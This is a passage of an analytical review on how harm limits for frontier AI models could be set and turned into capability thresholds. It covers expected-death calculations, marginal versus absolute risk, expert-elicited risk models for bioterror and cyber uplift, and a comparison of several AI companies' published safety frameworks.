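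This calculation is harder to apply to human extinction. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, lowering the yearly chance of extinction by one in a billion would save 8 expected lives and justify spending $40 million. But if the loss of all future generations counts too, the harm has no obvious upper bound. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe then seems to carry infinite severity. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, gives infinity, so the calculation rates a 1-in-10 chance of extinction as no worse than a one-in-a-trillion chance and can't help anyone choose between them.

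ALARP, which Feakins and colleagues offer as the solution, doesn't quite work if the harm is infinite. It lets a company accept the remaining risk once the cost of reducing it is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But making an infinite harm even slightly less likely has infinite benefit, so no finite cost is disproportionate. The company would have to spend everything it has, or not build the model. ALARP is usable only if someone puts a finite value on extinction, or names a probability so low that nobody has to act on it.

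The simplest fix is probably to limit the probability of extinction directly, without multiplying it by anything, but other industries' limits are little help in choosing the number. The Dutch curve was never meant for anything close to 8 billion deaths. If extended that far, it would allow a yearly probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³, and no conceivable evidence could show that a company had met that limit.

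### Using a limit on harm to set a limit on capability

Koessler and colleagues want a company to state how much harm it will tolerate, use a risk model to work out which capabilities would push the risk past that point, and then test its models for those capabilities. Because estimates of AI risk are so poor, they don't want a release to depend mainly on comparing an estimate with a limit. A threshold on harm is more principled, but one on capability is easier to assess.

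A common unit, such as expected deaths, would also expose inconsistencies. Without one, a company could unknowingly tolerate a hundred times more risk from cyberattacks than from pathogens. But a company that has committed to a limit can still understate its risk to stay under it. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among several assessors so that nobody controls the final figure. One would estimate the chance that terrorists acquire a pathogen, another the chance that they manage to release it, and so on.

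They also let a company keep a capability threshold when the estimates are evidence against it, if the company has good reason to distrust the estimates or if the capability brings large benefits. This is sensible while the estimates are unreliable, but a company eager to release a model will find it easy to claim either reason.

In their April 2026 review of open problems, Ziosi and colleagues also object that capability thresholds leave out how likely the harm is, but they are more doubtful about expressing risk as a number. A score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is, particularly when people use it to compare different kinds of danger. Koessler and colleagues see such comparisons as one of the main benefits they hope for. The doubt is fair, but a company that sets a capability threshold without estimating likelihood still accepts some risk, and that risk is harder to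 notice.

Ziosi and colleagues also find that the field has no accepted way to add up risks. Suppose five companies each keep four separate dangers below 1 in 10,000 per year. The total can still reach 5 × 4 ÷ 10,000, or 1 in 500. American rocket launches raised a smaller version of this problem. Koessler and colleagues describe how a single limit of 100 in a million replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. Combining those limits was easy because the hazards were few and regulators already measured them in the same way.

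Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should rule out an AI model. Some safety standards allow a reduction in one risk to offset an increase in another. This is hard to defend for catastrophic risks, because good protection against cyberattacks does not compensate the victims of an epidemic.

### Marginal risk and absolute risk

The same model can look safe or dangerous depending on what its developer compares it with. Absolute risk is the total risk from a model or activity, while marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it, usually given rival models and other tools. AI developers increasingly rely on marginal risk, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers measure it against different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the developer's previous model and competitors' models.

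If the baseline moves with each release, risk can build up without any release failing. Say that a new model may add at most 2 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, compared with the models already available, and that society would tolerate at most 10 in 100,000 from AI altogether. Each release adds 1.5 in 100,000. (These numbers, too, are invented.)

| Release | Risk added (per 100,000) | Within the marginal limit of 2? | Total risk from AI (per 100,000) | Within the absolute limit of 10? |
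|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.5 | Yes | 1.5 | Yes |
| 4th | 1.5 | Yes | 6.0 | Yes |
| 6th | 1.5 | Yes | 9.0 | Yes |
| 7th | 1.5 | Yes | 10.5 | No |
| 20th | 1.5 | Yes | 30.0 | No |

A higher absolute limit would only postpone the problem. After n releases the total is 1.5 × n, which passes any limit L once n exceeds L ÷ 1.5. Ziosi and colleagues, following a 2025 paper by Alaga and Chen, call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they don't allow a new system to introduce more risk than the current state of the art, so small increases can't accumulate.

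Competition can make things worse, because a company may count its rivals' unreleased models when it estimates how much risk its own would add. For example, two companies might each be about to release a model that would add a risk of 50 in 100,000. Each reasons that the other will go ahead anyway, so its own model adds almost nothing. Both then release, and the risk rises by 50 in 100,000, although neither company thinks it caused the increase. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could each behave recklessly in part because they expect the others to.

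There is still a good case for marginal risk. If attackers can already get equally good help elsewhere, withholding a model prevents very little harm and deprives customers of its benefits. Many cyberattacks would happen without AI, and it would be odd to count them against a developer. Researchers can also study marginal risk fairly directly by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Koessler and colleagues therefore usually prefer marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, as opposed to those it creates, such as AI systems escaping human control. They want companies to state the increase as an absolute number rather than a percentage, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

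The right measure depends largely on who is deciding. One company usually can't stop its rivals, so marginal risk fairly measures the difference its own choice makes. A government that can bind all the companies could prevent every release, so it should look at the total risk. A reasonable compromise is to freeze the baseline at a fixed date and count every later increase in risk against one running total. No single developer can keep that total and divide it among competitors, so someone else would have to.

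### Who should set the limit?

Better measurement would narrow the disagreement about how likely an attack is, but it wouldn't settle how many deaths are acceptable in exchange for a faster search for new medicines, or how much weight to give people not yet born. The NRC history describes setting safety criteria as a "predominantly social and political task", even in an industry with far better data than AI has.

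Koessler and colleagues find that regulators have mainly set their limits by looking at the risks people accept in ordinary life, such as driving, by copying other industries, or by weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied other industries, yet their limits still vary enormously. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Technical disagreement about the hazards surely can't explain this 100,000-fold difference alone.

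None of the three methods carries over well to AI. Drivers accept a risk to themselves for their own convenience, whereas someone who dies in an engineered epidemic may never have used the model. Copying another industry's threshold makes sense only if the benefits are similar. For example, maritime regulators borrowed a ratio of benefit to risk from aviation and used company revenue to measure the benefit, but an AI company's revenue could leave out most of the value of a scientific discovery. Ziosi and colleagues think cost-benefit analysis in general is poorly suited to safety decisions when uncertainty is high and many harms have no price.

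When a developer sets its own limit, it collects the revenue from a release while strangers bear most of the risk. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to choose a limit that is good for society, though they would rather have companies set one than nobody. In aviation the FAA decides how often catastrophic accidents are acceptable, and the manufacturers do not. (A public limit doesn't by itself require a regulator to approve each model.)

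Experts on AI mostly share this distrust of limits that companies set alone. Researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI invited 379 experts to take part in a survey in autumn 2024, and 166 did (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). About 70% of those invited were from the OECD's own network of advisers, and the rest were AI researchers outside it. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), though not everyone answered every question. A separate public consultation with open-ended questions drew 45 people.

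| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | +1.08 |

Of all the statements in the survey, respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and second most strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They also feared that companies would play down risks to stay under a limit (1.44).

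Respondents agreed much less about how the limits should work. The ALARP principle was fairly popular (0.90). Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, the central recommendation of Koessler and colleagues (including Jonas Schuett, who also co-wrote the survey), got only mild support (0.56). The average response on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block deployment was exactly zero. Respondents from the private sector were less keen than others on telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33).

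Schuett and colleagues chose whom to invite, so the averages don't represent AI experts in general, and nearly half of the respondents who gave a location lived in the United States or Britain. The researchers also never asked directly whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have led people to assume that they are. These problems probably don't explain the strong rejection of limits set by companies alone, but they may explain small differences between the other ratings.

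Some respondents worried that members of the public know too little about the technology to contribute. That is a good reason not to ask them to estimate the probability that a model helps someone cause an epidemic, but a much weaker reason to exclude them from deciding what probability to accept, since a virologist has no special authority on that question. But even a well-chosen national panel would be accepting risks on behalf of people in other countries, who would have no say and could die in the same epidemic.

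## How does a limit on harm become a test a model can pass or fail?

Once somebody has decided how many deaths are tolerable, a company needs a risk model to test an AI model against that limit, because no evaluation counts deaths. A risk model is an explicit chain of steps, with probabilities, that links an AI model's capabilities to harm in the world. The company can use it to estimate the expected deaths from a capability, and to work backwards from a limit on deaths to a limit on capability.

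*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps for building a risk model. Analysts choose threat scenarios, break each into parts, estimate the risk without AI, pick test scores that indicate the relevant abilities, estimate how much AI changes each part, and add up the results. The next example illustrates these steps with invented numbers.

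### Working backwards from twenty deaths

A scenario specifies who attacks, whom, and by what means. Here small groups try to release a pathogen among civilians. Twenty groups try each year, each has a 0.1% chance of success, and a success kills 10,000 people:

20 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 200 expected deaths a year

Say that society will tolerate 20 more. If the model changes nothing except the groups' chance of success, that chance may rise until the total reaches 220:

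220 ÷ (20 × 10,000) = 0.0011, or 0.11%

The model may therefore raise each group's chance by a tenth of what it was. Researchers call such an increase in a person's ability to do harm "uplift". The general rule is that the allowed relative uplift equals the tolerated extra deaths divided by the expected deaths without the model, so it depends heavily on how many groups there are:

| Groups that try each year | Expected deaths without the model | Highest permitted chance of success | Allowed relative uplift |
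|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0.2% | 100% |
| 20 | 200 | 0.11% | 10% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 0.101% | 1% |

Under the same limit on deaths, a company that believes two groups are trying to cause harm can release a model that doubles their chances of success, while a company that believes there are 200 such groups has to hold back a model that improves their chances by 2%.

A model might also encourage more groups to try. Two extra groups would use up the whole permitted increase (22 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 220), even if the model didn't improve any group's chance of success. If the number of groups and their chance of success both rise by 10%, the total rises by 42 to 242 (22 × 0.0011 × 10,000), which is more than twice the permitted increase.

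Nobody has observed enough attacks to measure a 0.1% success rate directly, so analysts estimate it from the success rates of an attack's stages. If an attack has five stages, and groups that reach each one pass it 50%, 20%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the time, the overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.001. Analysts can then estimate how much the model helps at each stage. Raising the third stage from 10% to 11% increases the overall chance by a tenth of its value, which uses the whole allowance. Raising every stage by about 1.9% of its value has the same effect, since 1.019⁵ is roughly 1.10. At a stage that groups already pass 95% of the time, even perfect help would raise the overall chance by only about 5% of its value.

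### From uplift to a test score

The company now knows that its model is allowed to raise a group's chance of success by at most 10%. But its evaluations produce scores such as "62% on a virology test", and no established table converts between such scores and changes in a group's chance of success.

Murray and colleagues have no way to calculate risk directly from capabilities, so they follow the nuclear industry and ask experts what a given score implies for each stage. Each expert makes an estimate alone, the group discusses the estimates, and then everyone estimates again. The organisers combine the second set. This is a variant of the Delphi method, developed in the 1950s to get estimates from groups without letting the loudest member dominate. A computer then draws many values from the experts' ranges to show how the uncertainties combine.

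Suppose a panel judges that a model scoring 40% on a test would raise attackers' success by 4%, one scoring 60% by 8%, and one scoring 80% by 25%. A 10% limit on that increase then corresponds to a score of about 62%. If another panel thinks a score of 60% already means a 15% increase, its threshold will be lower, and the test results don't show which panel is right.

Cyberattacks are the best-developed case. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) linked scores on two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, to nine attack scenarios, using both human experts and language models playing the part of experts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that the human panel worked on only one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. It also reports that leading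 models now solve about 93% of Cybench, so the test can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one. Each time this happens to a test, somebody has to repeat the expert exercise for its replacement.

Simulating experts with language models would be cheaper than consulting real ones. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) develops a way to evaluate simulated experts, but it cites an earlier study in which language models' ratings of future scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and had a positive bias.

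### How far apart the experts are

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies the method in full to one narrow danger, that a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Its risk model has six inputs: the number of people with a given level of training, the share of them who could make the virus, the share who would be stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic (about 20%), and the number of people who would then die (2.5 million as a central estimate).

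Righetti defines the dangerous capability by two test results. In a randomised trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and a panel of experts judges AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. If both happen, the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that the newly capable people are much less likely to try than trained biologists. Expected deaths rise by 12,000 a year.

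If extra deaths grow in proportion to the extra graduates who succeed, a limit of 20 extra deaths would allow the success rate to rise by 20 ÷ 12,000 × 10, or about 0.017 percentage points, which is one more success per 6,000 graduates. No affordable trial could detect so small a difference. A company with that limit could not show that its model was below the threshold and would have to rely on safeguards.

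Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked a broader group for the same kind of judgement. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If AI let half of all non-experts make influenza, the median was 1.25%. Oddly, the more direct danger got the lower figure. The difference may be noise, but a company using these answers to set a threshold would have to decide which one to believe.

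For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 47 biosecurity and virology experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, before the results of a trial with 153 novices came in. The median respondent expected 27% of novices with access to AI to complete three core laboratory tasks, and 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least, though the groups were small and this was a single trial.

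| Estimate | Yearly chance without the AI capability | Yearly chance with it |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti: epidemic started by a lone attacker | 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Eleven reviewers of the same model | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Forecasting Research Institute: median expert, human-caused epidemic | 0.3% | 1.5% if AI matches top virologists on the test |
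| Parry and colleagues: median respondent, human-caused outbreak | 0.3% (middle half of answers 0.005% to 1%) | 0.7% if AI makes novices five times as successful |

The medians are fairly close, but the ranges are very wide. Within the middle half of the answers that Parry and colleagues collected, the highest is 200 times the lowest. The range narrowed considerably once respondents had seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts. The results probably explain some of the narrowing, but people also move towards a group's opinion when they see it, so agreement alone doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

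Experts erred in opposite directions in the two surveys. Most of those in the earlier one thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. In the later one, experts greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices with lab work. A threshold on a test score depends on the link between the score and this practical help, which the experts misjudged.

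### A common threshold for cyberattacks

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to derive minimum thresholds that all frontier companies could share, so that outsiders could compare companies and check their claims. For misuse, they start from expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success. They divide cybercrime into ten kinds, from mass phishing to national-scale sabotage, and estimate what a model adds to each.

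Take ransomware attacks on large companies. Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI. A model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, adds a tenth as many, of which 60% succeed at $4 million each:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

Across all ten kinds the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model through an ordinary interface. They then multiply by a figure for exposure, which depends on how the company releases the model:

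| Who can use the model | Exposure relative to public access | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading the weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through an interface | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

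(Exposure varies within a row because vetting keeps out petty criminals more easily than spies.) For comparison they use $1 billion a year, taken from California's law on frontier AI. To stay below it, safeguards would have to cut exposure to 1 ÷ 67.9, or about 1.5% of public access. This is useful because it turns a limit on harm into a safeguard threshold that an auditor could in principle check. But the comparison is loose, because the Californian figure refers to damage from a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from large numbers of small crimes.

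Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that little evidence supports their inputs, most of which are their own assumptions. They put the total cost of cybercrime at $500 billion a year, based on an estimate with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, the harm from public access is $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion, always above the limit, while the harm from vetted access stays below it. But this check varies only the baseline cost of cybercrime. It doesn't vary the exposure figures, which have no source, or the assumption that AI increases the number of attempts by 2% to 20%, depending on the crime. If the exposure figures for vetted customers should be a little over three times higher, the harm from vetted access would exceed the limit too.

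The calculation also leaves out defenders' use of AI. Even if that cancelled all the added low-skill crime, about $18 billion would remain.

The 60% success rate in the ransomware example is more problematic. It comes from a simulated corporate network, where Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. When Anterola and colleagues multiply stage-by-stage probabilities from Barrett and colleagues, they get 8.4%. They do not resolve this sevenfold difference. The lower rate would reduce the ransomware figure from $12 billion to about $1.7 billion.

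Their proposed minimum threshold uses the simulated network but not the dollar figures. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards if a model completed the whole attack even once in a number of attempts fixed in advance, given standard software around the model and 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). No model released before 2026 had done this. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, so it would have crossed the threshold, as would Mythos Preview. Higher thresholds would cover finding unknown flaws in real software and breaking into well-defended targets.

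They chose "more than zero" because they would have had to defend any other figure, such as 5%. To avoid reacting to one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they specify, a single success in ten attempts puts the lower end at about 0.25%, so one success is still enough to cross the threshold. This may not matter much, since a model is unlikely to complete 32 steps by luck.

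The larger problem is that the harm model and the threshold are inconsistent. Anterola and colleagues calculate that public access to a model that never completes the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion of harm a year, nearly all of it from low-skill crime. That is far over the $1 billion limit, yet the model passes the test. They say the threshold is based on the jump from no completed attacks to some, not on the dollar figures. That is a reasonable way to choose a warning line, but it doesn't derive the line from a tolerated level of harm.

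### Why biology and AI research need different treatment

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but choose not to put numbers into it. Analysts can use records of past cybercrime to correct a bad estimate, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check estimates of the number of attempts, the success rate or the death toll.

They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and find that AI already helps a great deal with planning. Groups mostly fail at the stages that require materials and practical skill, so more help with planning may hardly change the outcome. But a risk model understates the danger if it counts only one of several ways past a stage. A group with three independent ways, each with a 10% chance of working, has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of getting past. New laboratory tools may also be making the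 practical stages easier.

Anterola and colleagues lack a set of expert estimates, stage by stage, of how much AI helps at those practical stages, measured from an explicit baseline and accepted by several companies. Existing studies each supply part of this. For instance, a 2024 experiment by the research organisation RAND compared teams with and without AI, but judged whole plans rather than separate stages. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe only what a threshold would look like. It might trigger when the combined estimates show that AI at least doubles the chance of success and that the increase comes from the practical stages. Unlike them, Righetti was willing to publish a number, with a very wide range, on similarly limited evidence.

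For AI systems that automate AI research, they give up on expected harm altogether, because faster research could make many dangers worse and has no single path to a catastrophe. They look for a line that companies' existing policies already imply. Anthropic's policy refers to progress at twice the normal rate, which they read as lasting a year, and OpenAI's to five times the normal rate for "several months". If "several" means three, both come to one extra year's worth of progress:

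Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 1 year = 1 year

OpenAI: (5 − 1) × ¼ year = 1 year

The proposed threshold is progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. Progress is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the company's best score rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.66 times as fast, below the threshold. Mythos Preview would have had to score about 175 to cross it.

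This threshold is the easiest of the three to apply, but its inputs are also rough. The trend comes from just two models released about a year apart, and Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart. They suggest that auditors may need to see internal models, because a company could lower its measured rate by delaying a release. Progress could also speed up because a company bought more computers, although they argue that rapid progress would justify extra precautions whatever caused it. The measure also lags, because a model's score reflects research done before that model could help with it.

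### Updating a risk estimate with new evidence

Righetti's model and the cyber calculation each produce an estimate for one moment. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to set thresholds that analysts can update as evidence arrives. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each circle (a "node") stands for something uncertain and each arrow shows that one node influences another. Each node has probabilities that depend on the nodes with arrows pointing to it.

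A network with two nodes is enough to show the arithmetic, again with invented numbers. The first node is whether a model can write phishing messages as well as an expert, which analysts think 30% likely. The second is whether a large phishing campaign succeeds, with a 50% chance if the model has that skill and 10% if it doesn't. Before any testing, the chance of success is:

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 22%

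The model then passes a test that a skilled model passes 90% of the time and an unskilled one 20% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the model is skilled:

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 66%

The chance of a successful campaign rises to 0.66 × 0.5 + 0.34 × 0.1, or about 36%. If the company had promised to add safeguards at 30%, it would have to add them after this one result. A poor test would change the estimate less, so a company wouldn't have to treat every passed test as proof. Analysts can also work backwards from a successful campaign to its likely causes, or change one node at a time to see which matters most.

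A real network would have many more nodes, covering defences as well as attacks. Jackson and colleagues sketch the part that concerns phishing, with nodes for realistic content, personal targeting, automation and the volume of attacks. They also collect evidence that could inform the probabilities. In one experiment, 54% of people clicked on links in automated AI messages, about the same as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The example is illustrative, though, and doesn't give a threshold that a company could apply.

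Jackson and colleagues would count an expert's opinion as a set number of imaginary observations, so that real data gradually outweighs it. If an expert says 50% and the analysts treat that as ten observations, five of them successes, 4 successes in 20 real cases bring the estimate to (5 + 4) ÷ 30, or 30%. The analysts must judge how many observations the opinion is worth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce, that industry reports may exaggerate threats to sell products, and that the network becomes obsolete unless someone keeps revising both its structure and its numbers.

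### Problems that more data won't easily solve

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these methods. A central problem was the gap between test scores and the inputs that risk models need. Researchers design tests to be repeatable and to compare AI models under controlled conditions, but a risk model needs inputs that reflect what happens when a determined attacker meets a defender who adapts. Relying on experts to fill the gap partly makes up for tests that don't measure the right thing.

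Another problem is that most risk models treat their inputs as independent. With ten inputs, there are 45 pairs that might be related, and an AI model that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others. Ignoring these relationships can change the estimate a lot. If 10% of groups pass each of two stages, and the stages are independent, 1% pass both. But if one group in ten is competent enough to pass both stages and the other nine fail both, the pass rate at each stage is still 10%, but 10% of groups pass both.

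Risk models also cover only the scenarios that somebody thought to include, so workshop participants saw many current estimates as lower bounds. If a lower bound exceeds the limit, the model is too dangerous, but an estimate of this kind can't show that a model is safe.

Finally, nobody can check these risk models against the catastrophes they are meant to help prevent, because those catastrophes haven't happened. Participants suggested checking parts of the models instead, for example by using a controlled trial to test an estimate of how much AI helps novices. They were divided about using language models to simulate experts. Language models can supply estimates cheaply, but they might then be helping to judge the risk of systems much like themselves.

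The workshop favoured several simple risk models over one elaborate one. If one safeguard reduces risk more than another across models with different assumptions, a company can act on that ranking even when the models' estimates of total harm differ widely.

### Rough numbers and false precision

Publishing rough estimates exposes hidden disagreements. A policy that forbids "meaningful uplift" depends on some belief about how many attackers there are and how often they fail. Someone who believes there are two groups of attackers and someone who believes there are 200 can both endorse the policy without noticing that they disagree. Righetti provides an online calculator in which readers can replace any input with their own.

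Ziosi and colleagues' concern that risk scores can look more precise than they are applies to all these estimates. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* argues that a network guards against false precision by using ranges of probability. Ranges help only if they reflect the real uncertainty, and experts can be as overconfident about a range as about a single figure. Several workshop participants thought that extra detail could create a "false sense of accuracy" when the data is poor. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that estimates for rare catastrophes may produce a very broad range and no clear threshold. It argues for "good, not perfect" thresholds with wide safety margins.

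Both sides have a point, and whose matters more depends on where the limit falls relative to the estimated range. Righetti's 90% range for expected deaths with the AI capability runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. If society would tolerate at most 100, the estimate is good enough to act on, because even the low end is far above the limit. If the limit were 10,000, the estimate couldn't establish whether expected deaths exceed it, and a company that quoted only the central figure of 14,000 would be overstating its certainty.

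In that situation the company can still use the risk model to find out which uncertainty matters most. In the example with 2, 20 or 200 groups, a better biology test would help much less than better intelligence about the number of groups. Without that intelligence, a cautious company would have to assume 200 groups and allow only 1% uplift. If no test can detect an uplift that small, the company can't rely on a passing score and has to limit who can use the model or show that its safeguards would stop an attacker.

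## What thresholds do AI companies use now?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have published thresholds that mostly describe in words something dangerous a model might be able to do. xAI's published thresholds use numbers that measure how often its model answers forbidden questions and how often it lies. None of these five leading companies' thresholds starts from a tolerated number of deaths.

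The companies revise these policies often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and that was still the newest version listed on the policy's web page after an update on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI has two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" and "Critical" levels of capability. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, has three tiers, and the upper two correspond closely to High and Critical. OpenAI (2026) calls the older document the foundation of its approach, although the company announced in August that it would revise that document.

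Meta has issued a second version of its policy under a new name, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. xAI published its Risk Management Framework in August 2025, and Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

| Company | Risk | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known biological and chemical weapons | Model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Filters, access controls and security at least as strong as today's | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
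| Anthropic | Automated AI research | Model could replace all the company's research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Logging of all critical development work, research into stronger security, outside review of the risk report | As above |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons (tier 2) | Model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Safeguards before deployment | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
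| OpenAI | Cyberattacks (tier 3) | Model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets | Safeguards during development as well | As above |
| Google DeepMind | Biological and other mass-casualty weapons | Model helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A safety case before general release | An internal governance body |
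| Meta | Any listed catastrophe (High) | Deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario | Deployment only once safeguards cut the risk to "moderate or lower" | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Meta | Any listed catastrophe (Critical) | Further development could "substantially contribute", or deployment could "uniquely enable" a scenario and nothing can mitigate the risk | Limits on development too | As above |
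| xAI | Help with weapons and similar misuse | Model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | Condition of deployment | xAI |
| xAI | Loss of control | Model must be dishonest less than 1 time in 2 on the MASK benchmark | Condition of deployment | xAI |

### What happens at the threshold

At all five companies, insiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether it can go ahead anyway. At Meta, the same two officials rate a model's danger before safeguards and then judge whether the safeguards have reduced it enough.

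Anthropic's board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve going ahead if the case for it relies heavily on marginal risk. At least 200 employees see the full risk report. Once a model can automate AI research, Anthropic must also get an outside review of any report whose public version leaves out important information. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, but they can't block a release.

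When a model crosses a threshold, the protections a company promises can be weaker than those it recommends for the industry. Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because since February 2026 it no longer promises to meet the higher standard alone. The difference is largest for novel weapons, meaning new agents that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, which is strong enough to frustrate even well-resourced attackers. It promises that its own protections will be at least as strong as those it already has for known weapons and will cover more kinds of request. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to strengthen its security when a model crosses this more dangerous threshold.

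Meta's policy has a similar oddity. For a High model, it calls for access controls and security protections to prevent theft or tampering, but for a Critical model, which is more dangerous, it calls for them only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

Thresholds also cover only some of the dangers that companies act on. Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattacks, while OpenAI and Meta both have one. Yet in late November 2026 Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer if the company was "not satisfied" with its progress by January. That decision would rest on the company's own judgement, and nobody outside it could say in advance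 how much progress would be enough.

The threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to write better thresholds. Anthropic would count it as crossed if AI compressed two years of ordinary progress into one. If more computing power and better methods multiply the effective scale of AI training by 9 in a normal year, they would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9) in a year of doubled progress.

In July, Anthropic clarified that steady progress doesn't count toward the threshold, even if AI is responsible for much of it. Suppose the rate of progress would have halved because researchers had used up the easy ideas, but AI tools kept it steady. Research would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but the model would still be below the threshold. Anthropic drew the distinction because it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration. That's defensible, but a company could come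 to depend on AI for most of its research without crossing the threshold, as long as the models couldn't also replace its staff outright.

### One biological weapon, several thresholds

Biological weapons allow the closest comparison because all five companies cover them. The companies have similar attackers in mind. Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate science degree, OpenAI specifies anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Meta refers to small cells of people with low or moderate skill.

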